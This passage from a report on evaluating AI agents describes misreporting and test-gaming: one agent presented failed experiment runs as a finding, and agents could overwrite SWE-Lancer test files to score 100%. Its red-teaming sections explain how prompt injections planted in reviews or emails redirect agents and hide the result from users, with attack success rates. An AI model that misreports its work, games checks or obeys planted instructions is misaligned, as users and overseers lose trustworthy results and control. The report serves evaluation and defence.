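Even this index simplifies freelance work. Evaluators judge the agent's work in place of the client, who never saw it. The index also leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, though much real freelancing is finding out what the client wants. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that its tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not show that agents could take over whole professions.

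### Judging agents as employees

An organisation can avoid some of these simplifications by testing agents on its own work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed choosing tasks from people's actual jobs, having someone who knows the job judge the results, and repeating the exercise as models improve. The researcher who tried this on his own job found that the agents failed every task.

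Epoch, a research institute that studies AI progress, then extended the test to other staff. It gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

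One of the mistakes shows how 65% can greatly overstate the value of the work. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other language models but limited the length of their output too tightly, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. The work might have passed a check that the experiment had run, the data were complete and the write-up had a conclusion, but that conclusion would have misled a colleague who relied on it.

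Epoch's choice of tasks partly explains why none met the standard. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If tasks are removed from the test once agents can do them, the remaining ones will always make agents look unready. But the removed task is also a good example of what supporters of this approach want, because Epoch trusted an agent with the job after its staff had found the results good enough to use.

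In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Running a small shop is one of the few jobs that agents have done both in a mock environment and for real. Backlund and Petersson (2025), of the company Andon Labs, built the simulated version, *Vending-Bench*. The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. It sets prices and orders stock by emailing suppliers, whose replies a language model writes. A formula determines how many items customers buy. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock.

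Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200, well ahead of the one person who tried the simulation, but it was far from reliable. Every model failed in some runs, often because the agent misunderstood when a delivery would arrive and never recovered from the mistake. Someone who looked only at the average could have concluded that Claude was ready to run a vending machine.

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tested an agent on real work. In the first phase of *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, with people restocking the shelves. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money. Customers talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account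 it had made up. Anthropic said it would not hire the agent for the job.

The models and the products were different, so this was not a controlled comparison. But customers in *Vending-Bench* can only buy or not buy, while those in the office could haggle, tease the shopkeeper and claim to deserve a discount. The agent, trained to be helpful, tended to give in, which caused several of the losses.

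In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models ran the shop with better records of costs and customers, and a second agent acted as their manager. The business also opened in New York and London, and losing weeks became rare. The agents were still easy to fool. They were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance until a staff member told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. When *The Wall Street Journal* let a version of the agent run a machine in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away its stock, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

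The shop supports the case for real work because it exposed weaknesses that the simulation had missed. It also supports the case for mocks, because developers improved the agent by finding what went wrong and changing its tools. That is easier when they can replay the same situation, and they cannot replay that month in San Francisco with a different model and the same customers.

### Noise, cost and changing standards

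Testers can measure inconsistency in human judgement and correct for it, as METR did, or reduce it by asking several people. The three evaluators on the Remote Labor Index reached 94.4% agreement, according to Scale Labs. Those who prefer scripted checks argue that human judgement is too inconsistent to serve as a measure, and maintainers who turn down a third of the work that their own projects once accepted seem to support this view. But if reviewers are sometimes too harsh and sometimes too lenient, their errors largely cancel out over many reviews, whereas rerunning a script that ignores documentation does not correct the omission.

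The cost of human review is a more serious problem. Microsoft could run its ThinkingBox agents about 122,000 times because software did nearly all the checking, while METR's four maintainers reviewed a few hundred patches. Scale Labs acknowledges that manual evaluation makes it hard to test new agents often. Human review is too expensive for measuring how consistent an agent is over 20 attempts at each of 500 tasks. A tester can use scripts or automated judges for most runs and pay people to examine a sample. The sample needs to cover each new generation of models, because that is where the Remote Labor Index's automated judge went wrong.

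Results that depend on people are also harder for outsiders to check. Scale Labs keeps 230 of the 240 projects private so that developers can't train their models on them, but this also prevents other researchers from examining most of the work. In its review, *Remote Labor Index*, Epoch AI labels the index "Not enough info" instead of rating it good or bad.

METR expects that maintainers' standards may also change as agents write more code. Maintainers might become stricter because they have more to read, or stop caring about conventions that exist mainly for human readers. An agent's acceptance rate could then rise or fall even if its work stayed the same. Resubmitting the same human patches each year would reveal such a change, because their acceptance rate would move too. But today's standard is the right one for deciding whether to use an agent now, even if it makes comparison with last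 year difficult.

The most important objection is that people accept bad work. Microsoft's traveller would have accepted the agent's false report about the quiet room, and a client without 3D software might have paid for GPT-5.5's bathroom. Acceptance is poor evidence when the fault is somewhere the recipient never looks, but it is good evidence when the recipient can inspect the work and has a reason to, like a maintainer who will have to look after the code for years.

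METR accounted for this in its scoring by counting a patch as a success only if it passed the automatic tests and a maintainer then agreed to merge it. A patch that broke something the maintainer overlooked could therefore still fail.

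## The case for testing agents under attack

Some customers in Anthropic's office shop tried to fool the agent, but most of the tests described so far were benign. Security testers argue that a benign test, whether a script or a person judges the result, measures the wrong thing for an agent that will read email from strangers. They also want red-teaming, where people or programs search for inputs that make the agent fail or do harm.

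A benign test estimates an agent's average failure rate on inputs that resemble ordinary use. An attacker looks for a single input on which the agent is likely to fail, then uses it as often as is useful. An agent might fail on one ordinary email in 10,000 and still fail nearly every time on an email written to make it fail. The benign test would miss this because no ordinary customer would write such an email.

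Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. A 1% failure rate may be tolerable if failures affect customers at random, but it leaves the agent poorly protected against a fraudster who can send 300 messages.

The formula tends to overstate the danger because real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by Gray Swan, an AI security company, in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts do little against the hard ones. Even so, the 4.7% rate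 greatly understates what a persistent attacker could do.

### How a prompt injection works

Red-teamers who test agents concentrate on prompt injection. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London. While comparing hotels, the agent reads a review in which someone has planted an instruction to book the most expensive hotel in Paris. A human assistant would know that a hotel reviewer has no authority to spend the traveller's money. A language model receives both the request and the review as text, with no formal marker separating instructions from information, so it has to infer which text to obey and sometimes gets this wrong.

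The two bookings don't conflict, so the agent can reserve both the London and Paris rooms and truthfully report that London is booked. The traveller may not notice until the card statement arrives. A check for only the London booking would pass. Checking the whole final database, as τ-bench does, would reveal the extra booking, but only if the tester had included the planted review in the mock environment.

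Some attacks also conceal their effects from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email in the inbox causes the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, so the user misses the deadline. Most agent software logs tool calls, but the logs are so long and complicated that few users could find the problem there.

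### Scoring usefulness and security separately

The two hotel tasks come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which established the usual format for these tests. Its four mock environments are an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank, each with its own records. The first version paired 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. In each case, the attacker's text sits somewhere an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email.

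Ordinary code checks the final records to decide whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using language models to simulate the tools or judge the runs, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the simulator or the judge. This risk seriously limits emulators like ToolEmu when the test involves hostile text.

AgentDojo reports three scores:

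- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any side effects from the attack.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

A single score would be easy to misread. An agent that stopped work whenever it read anything suspicious would have an attack success rate near zero, but it would be useless to anyone whose inbox contained a hostile email. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes this fault in PromptGuard, a detection tool that discards any document it flags, including the information the agent needed. Under one attack, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than a rival defence, but the agent completed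 the user's task only 16.19% of the time.

An agent can also withstand an attack because it is unable to do what the attacker wants. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, possibly because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had redirected them. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how testers can use AgentDojo to check whether an agent is capable of the attacker's task, by assigning it openly as though the user had asked for it.

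The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 combinations of tasks, and researchers still use it. *StepGuard* (2026) pairs it with a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties. Without those instructions, an agent could do well by ignoring every instruction it finds in a document, even though real work often requires following some of them, such as the steps in an installation guide.

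### Published attacks and newly devised ones

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a study of how much the choice of attacks affects test results. The institute used AgentDojo to test an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time. In the workspace environment, the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases.

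Red-teamers from CAISI and AISI then devised attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others, so that success could not come from tailoring an attack to a particular task. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which the team had not used during development.

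Both tests used the same agent. It resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor, but a few skilled people working on this one model showed that attacks were still a serious problem. A buyer who saw only the 11% could reasonably have thought the problem was nearly under control.

CAISI also measured how repeating attacks affects their success rate, using five harmful tasks that ranged from sending an innocuous email to a stranger to running a malicious program. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each attack to 80% with 25 attempts. Attacks succeeded far more often on some tasks than on others, and CAISI recommends reporting each task's results separately because the consequences differ so much. An attack that steals a company's files may matter more than one that sends a harmless email, even if it works much less often.

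### Opening the test to the public

The people at two government institutes know only some of the tricks attackers might try. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan ran a public competition, sponsored by AISI and several AI developers, with $171,800 in prizes. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their stated policies, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. The agents were built on 22 models and attacked in 44 simulated scenarios.

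About 62,000 attempts, or 3.4%, succeeded, and every model was compromised repeatedly. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. These two rates are not comparable with the 3.4% because a session can contain several attempts.

Dziemian and colleagues analysed a second Gray Swan competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Winning was harder this time because, in most of the 41 scenarios, attackers had to make the agent take a harmful action and also keep its final message from revealing the attack. Participants succeeded 8,648 times overall, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, they found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in the final results. Successes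 rose roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, which suggests that participants would have found more in a longer competition.

These results also suggest that benign tests may not help a buyer choose a secure agent. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the attack success rates and the models' scores on a test of difficult science questions (*r* = −0.31), which could easily be due to chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on the science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. For this reason, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends comparing models' security directly.

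Gray Swan has since made the competition a recurring event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds between the start of 2026 and August.

### Results for the 2026 models

Developers now test new models on attacks saved from these competitions. They usually report the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a given scenario. Two safety documents from 2026, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 in July and OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra in September, give the following figures:

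| Model | Success within 15 attempts, July set (1,130 attacks) | Success within 15 attempts, September set (1,810 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | not reported | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

Both developers' newest models did much better than their predecessors. But their attack success rates, 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for Astra, come from different tests, so they don't show that Opus 5 is four times as secure. GPT-5.6 Sol took both tests, and attacks succeeded more often against it in September. The September set includes attacks from a later competition, which may be harder to resist, and the two tests may also have used different safeguards.

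An independent tester can run the same attacks on different companies' models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes models as recent as GPT-6.2 Astra. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was lowest for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 2.3%, and highest for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that runs one of the weaker models on its own computers would have to provide much of the protection itself.

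An agent's vulnerability to attack depends on the type of work it does as well as the model it uses. VentureBeat reported that attackers failed in all 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in one coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical desktop, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards. A good result for an agent that writes code is therefore weak evidence that it will resist attacks when filling in web forms.

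Safeguards outside the model can change the result again. Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a web-browsing agent in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. With extended reasoning switched on, attackers succeeded at least once in 11 scenarios. Anthropic then added programs that inspect incoming material and block dangerous outgoing tool calls, and no attack succeeded. The second result is the most relevant to a customer who will always have these safeguards, while the first is relevant to a developer who builds a product on the bare model.

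### Why a fixed set of attacks wears out

A fixed set of attacks is another scripted check, and an agent can pass it for reasons that don't carry over to real use. Developers can train a model on the known attacks or build a filter that recognises them, but a real attacker will write something new. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is extremely easy to stop any specific attack with a weak defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise notes that a model trained on the attacks that beat its predecessor may still fail against unfamiliar ones, even in the same scenario.

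Even a difficult set of attacks becomes easy for models to resist within a year or so. The organisers of the 2025 competition saved 4,700 successful attacks as a benchmark. At first, ten attempts were enough to break most models in nearly every scenario. By mid-2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting the benchmark because Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. OpenAI dropped two of its older injection tests for the same reason. Testers need new attacks to tell whether the models have become much more secure or just good at resisting the kinds of attack in those sets.

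In adaptive testing, the attacker changes the attack in response to what the agent does. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) applied this to two defences that add wording to the prompt to help the model stick to the user's request. An automated attack succeeded against both more than 95% of the time, and human red-teamers also got past them hundreds of times. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gave an automated attacker hundreds of rounds to learn from its failures, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed.

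The defence that held in that study was an ordinary program that checked each reply before the user saw it. It let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. However, the attackers were trying to extract secrets, and a program can search a reply for a known secret. It would be much harder to write a program that detects an unwanted hotel booking, since that depends on which bookings the traveller wanted.

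Help Net Security reports a more recent example of how ready-made and adaptive attacks differ. Researchers trained small models with a new method called PIPETTE, after which ready-made attacks in AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, chosen because the unprotected model was known to fail on them. The two rates come from different tasks, so adaptation alone does not explain the gap, but the lower rate would have been a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

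The same researchers found that a large number of attacks can be misleading too. One automated tool produced 7,132 working attacks on a model and another produced 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies with methods that neither had been trained on. In the worst case, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The sample is small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried. Their explanation is that the tools tend to find a trick that works and then reword it, so thousands of successes may represent only a few kinds of attack.

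Some tests that developers describe as adaptive are only partly adaptive. For its coding test of Opus 5, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from experience. Shade had practised on earlier models in the same 40 scenarios before its attacks were used against Opus 5. About 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, in 13 scenarios. But attacks learned on weaker models often fail on stronger ones. In the second competition, none of the saved attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Shade might therefore have done better if it had practised on Opus 5 itself, just as CAISI's red-teamers did far better once they had studied the model they were attacking.

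Fixed sets are still useful for comparisons. If every model faces the same 1,130 attacks, their scores can't differ because one model faced a cleverer attacker. A developer can also rerun an old set after each update to check that a repaired weakness has not returned. It makes sense to use a fixed set for these purposes and an adaptive attacker to look for new weaknesses.

### How far to trust an attack rate

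Critics of red-teaming point out that the results depend on who did the attacking, and the second competition is good evidence for this. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Had that person not taken part, several models would have looked more secure than they were.

Comparisons between models are less affected by this. Gray Swan hid the models' names, most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the ranking stayed largely stable throughout the competition. Testers can also publish results for several levels of effort, as OpenAI does in its tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into giving forbidden help. As with pass^*k* in τ-bench, the model passes at *n* attempts only if it resists all *n*. These results show how quickly a defence weakens as the attacker makes more attempts, but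 they don't measure how well it resists attackers with better methods.

Attack rates also don't predict how often attacks will succeed in real use. Participants in the second competition could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually have neither advantage, and Anthropic adds that repeated attempts increase their risk of being caught. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks.

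This seems right about the attackers' knowledge but too strong about their skill. A criminal group might be more capable than the average competitor, and it could spread an attack over several exchanges. It could also put one text on a public web page where thousands of agents would read it. A shopkeeper can use the published rates to choose between two agents, but can't multiply 2% by the number of emails the shop receives to estimate its losses. The number of successful attacks depends mostly on how many people attack the shop and how well they do it, and no test of the agent measures that.

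Failing to find a working attack doesn't prove that none exists, just as Dijkstra said of bugs. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called Opus 5's result in the 129 browser scenarios a big deal, but noted that OpenAI had admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved. The result is good evidence that the safeguards stop attacks like the ones Anthropic tried, but much weaker evidence about attacks nobody has thought of yet. Anthropic was still preparing a live bounty for Opus 5, in which outsiders would attack the model directly. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan has also organised a three-week public bounty on the software that runs agents in products.

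Even a well-funded search can miss an attack, so Dziemian and colleagues recommend designing the surrounding system so that a successful injection can do little damage. The system can restrict what the agent can do, or keep untrusted text away from the part that decides which tools to call. A shopkeeper could apply the same principle by requiring a person to approve any refund above $50. That would limit the loss from each fraudulent refund, even if no tester had found the attack behind it.

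## Does the check accept only completed tasks?

The shopkeeper's first assumption was that a pass means the agent did the task. Supporters of mock environments admit that some checks accept tasks the agent hasn't completed, but they consider each case a repairable fault in how the test was built. Supporters of judging agents by real work reply that a script always leaves something out, no matter how often it is repaired. Since 2025, several groups have audited popular benchmarks and shown how these faults arise and how much they change the scores.

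### Ten benchmarks under inspection

Zhu and colleagues drew on 17 widely used agent benchmarks to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity, outcome validity, and how openly a benchmark reports its weaknesses. They applied it to ten open-source benchmarks, reading the papers and code and giving one point for each item satisfied. Seven of the ten had flaws in outcome validity, seven had flaws in task validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

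A benchmark that loses a point may still have correct scores, since its unit tests may be good even if its builders never measured their quality. So Zhu and colleagues also ran experiments to see how much the flaws mattered.

In their best-known result, Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that returns nothing on τ-bench. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks. An agent running on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks. In some of the airline tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to refuse. A correct run leaves the database unchanged, and these tasks require no particular text in the agent's messages, so *r*<sub>action</sub> and *r*<sub>output</sub> are both 1 before the agent has done anything.

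Requiring an agent to pass each task repeatedly does not expose the do-nothing agent. Its pass^*k* is 38% for every *k* because it passes the same tasks each time.

Some of GPT-4o's passes on those tasks may have been deserved. An agent that looked up the ticket and explained the rule to the customer should pass, but it would leave the database unchanged, as would an agent that ignored the customer, so the check passes both. Zhu and colleagues use the case to illustrate both kinds of invalidity, because the check accepts a run in which nobody answered the customer, and an agent can pass without being able to read the ticket rules.

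WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites, had weaknesses in how it marked written answers. Its text matching ignored anything extra in a reply, and its judge model accepted an empty reply on tasks that have no answer. The judge model could also accept a wrong total. One question asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport, and the reference answer is 63 minutes. The judge model accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which totals 53. Zhu and colleagues estimate that such faults inflated WebArena scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

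The faults in KernelBench were larger and harder to see. Agents in this benchmark write kernels, small programs that do calculations on a graphics processor, and a fuzz test checks each kernel against a reference version. The test varied the numbers in the input arrays but never the arrays' shape or memory layout, so a kernel that broke on an array of a different size could pass. In a few tasks, even the numbers did not affect the correct answer. One asks for the average of a softmax, a function whose *n* outputs always add up to 1. The average is 1/*n* whatever the input, so a program that always returned that constant would match the reference.

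To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues had a language model look for flaws in sample kernels and write tests for them. They checked the tests by hand, then ran them on kernels from an earlier research project. The share of correct kernels was 31 percentage points lower than KernelBench had reported. The difference might be larger or smaller for other kernels.

In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the agent could access the files that contained the tests. A password kept the agent from reading the tests, but the agent could still replace the files and score 100% without completing a single job. Moving the files out of the agent's reach would fix this completely. KernelBench is harder to fix, because someone has to think of all the ways the inputs could vary.

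### How a wrong patch passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified has no such opening, according to Zhu and colleagues, but its tests can still accept wrong code. The projects' developers wrote most of these tests to confirm one particular fix, and an agent may write a different fix.

In a task from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, the original test accepted an incomplete fix. The task was to make a function that fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values handle missing values. The test removed *x* and *y* from the same rows. One agent's patch discarded the missing *x* values and the missing *y* values separately, then stopped with an error if the two lists had different lengths. The lists always had the same length in the test, so the patch passed. But it produces an error when a value is missing only from *x*, a case the request also covered.

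Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found this patch by having GPT-4o write additional tests. They ran each new test on the human fix and on the agents' patches, and two of the researchers reviewed the cases where the results differed. In SWE-bench Verified, 26 of the 500 tasks, or 5.2%, had tests that were too weak. Even on those tasks, only 92 of the 584 passing patches, or 15.7%, were wrong. The 93 professional developers OpenAI had employed to vet the benchmark had accepted all 26 tasks.

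Some false passes occurred because the software that read the test logs misread results that ran over two lines. Correcting it exposed 79 patches that should have failed. With both corrections, Yu and colleagues found 169 wrongly accepted patches, and 11 of the 45 agents on the leaderboard changed rank. The top two agents had scored 55% and 54.2%, and afterwards both scored 53.6%. An error of about a point hardly matters for a rough estimate of how good coding agents are, but it was larger than the original gap between the top two.

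In a later and much more thorough audit, *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) first wrote tests for code that the existing tests never ran. They then had a language model produce deliberately wrong patches that the tests accepted, and wrote further tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents that had previously passed, or 19.78%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

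The earlier audit found weak tests in about 5% of tasks, and this one strengthened the tests for about half. Both covered the same 500 tasks, though with different agents, so most of the difference probably comes from the effort put into the search. A low count of false passes may therefore mean either that a check is sound or that the search for false passes was not thorough.

Some of the extra rejections are debatable, though. One request asked that Django, a web framework, pass a database password to another program in a new way. The human fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches did not, so they fail if someone has stored the password as a number. A careful maintainer would want the conversion, but the request as *SWE-ABS* summarises it does not mention numbers. Yu, Cao and colleagues took precautions against unfair tests, including a step that removes details specific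 to the human fix and a vote by three models on whether an alternative patch is equivalent. Their claim that one pass in five was wrong still depends on how well those precautions worked.

### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports nearly the opposite problem with the same benchmark. It describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found that 59.4% of the tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable programmer.

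The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails immediately. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests covered work that was not in the description. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed on the other two.

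These faults also change what a pass means. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new option called `edit_only` that the description did not specify. The model had evidently seen material about the finished project in training, because its reasoning included the fact that Django added this option in a later version. When a test rejects correct solutions for using a different name, an agent can pass by remembering the required name, and its score then reflects memory as well as programming skill.

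Brand and Denain (2025) had earlier estimated, in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for Epoch AI, that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. They took 85 tasks that none of the five leading agents had solved, examined 40, and found 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two agents had solved gave 10%. They judged tasks strictly to get an upper limit. OpenAI's audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are flawed, even if every task outside the audit is sound. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

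Epoch's estimate that 5 to 10% of tasks are flawed was mainly about unclear descriptions and overly strict tests. Brand and Denain mentioned separately that a patch might pass while introducing new bugs, which could make reported scores too high. Their percentage does not include tasks with this problem, so it is not an upper limit on false passes.

OpenAI's result and METR's review seem to conflict, but both can be right because they cover different samples. METR looked at failing patches from three projects, and maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch on only one of 27 tasks. OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and broken tests are more common among such tasks.

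In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, but it withdrew the recommendation in July after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer study. Software agents supervised by a researcher confirmed that 200 of them were broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. A separate group of engineers, five to each task, confirmed 249, or 34.1%.

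The two groups disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents chose in 4.1%. *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests for a similar share of tasks in a sample from SWE-bench Pro as in SWE-bench Verified, although agents scored much lower on Pro at the time. A difficult task can have a lenient check, and an agent's low score is not evidence that it completed the tasks it passed.

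An audit of failed runs can't find false passes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 failed runs from five benchmarks in which agents operate ordinary software, and it acknowledges that a matching audit of passes remains to be done. Developers have more reason to investigate a failure that makes their agent look bad than to investigate a pass, so the published counts may make false fails look more common than they are.

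A check that was sound when written can later reject completed tasks. OSWorld, a test of agents on desktop computers, used live websites for some of its browser tasks and located the results by the names of elements on the page. By the time Zhu and colleagues examined it, changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score on the browser section by 28 percentage points.

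### What a pass is worth

How much these errors matter depends on how often the agent completes the task. Suppose it succeeds in 40% of its runs, and the check accepts 95% of the successful runs and 20% of the failed ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 400 succeed, and 380 of those pass. Of the 600 failed runs, 120 pass. The agent's pass rate is 50%, but only 380 of its 500 passes, or 76%, are completed tasks.

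In general, if *p* is the true success rate, *a* the share of good runs that the check accepts and *b* the share of bad runs that it accepts, then

pass rate = *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)

and

share of passes that are real = *ap* / [*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)].

With the same check and an agent that truly succeeds 80% of the time, 760 good runs and 40 bad ones pass, so 95% of the passes are real:

| True success rate | Pass rate | Passes that are real | Fails that are false |
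|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 76% | 4% |
| 80% | 80% | 95% | 20% |

The better agent's pass rate is exactly right because its 40 false passes happen to cancel out its 40 false fails. A pass rate can therefore be correct even when the check misjudges individual runs. The last column also helps to explain OpenAI's findings. As agents improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so false fails make up a growing share of their failures.

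The check performs much worse on very hard tasks. If the agent truly succeeds in only 5% of runs, the check passes about 24% of runs, and only one in five of those passes is real. This makes it very hard to show that an agent has begun to do something new, since a check that works well for routine jobs may produce mostly false evidence at the limit of the agent's ability.

Rerunning an agent until the check accepts its work increases the chance of accepting bad work. If the agent cannot do the task and each attempt has an independent 20% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%. Real attempts are not independent, so the actual figure would depend on the task.

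The arithmetic also assumes that *b* is the same for both agents, which may not be true. A more capable agent's wrong answers are often more plausible, and a check that catches crude mistakes could accept a larger share of subtle ones. Testers would have to measure *a* and *b* again for each generation of agents before using them to correct a score.

A stricter check usually rejects more good runs as well as more bad ones. Suppose stronger tests cut the share of bad runs accepted from 20% to 5%, but also cut the share of good runs accepted from 95% to 80%. The agent that completes the task in 40% of its runs would now pass 35% of them, and 91% of those passes would be real. Someone deciding whether to trust a finished piece of work would prefer the strict check. A developer measuring progress might not, because it would fail a fifth of the agent's good runs.

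### Repairs that work

The easiest fix is to run an agent that does nothing and publish its score. If it passes any tasks, the builder can examine them before anyone else uses them. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a test for general assistants, reported any trivial baseline, which was a search engine. In the τ-bench airline tasks, a builder could require the agent to tell the customer that the ticket cannot be changed, then ask a judge model the single question of whether it did so, as Microsoft does with the quiet room.

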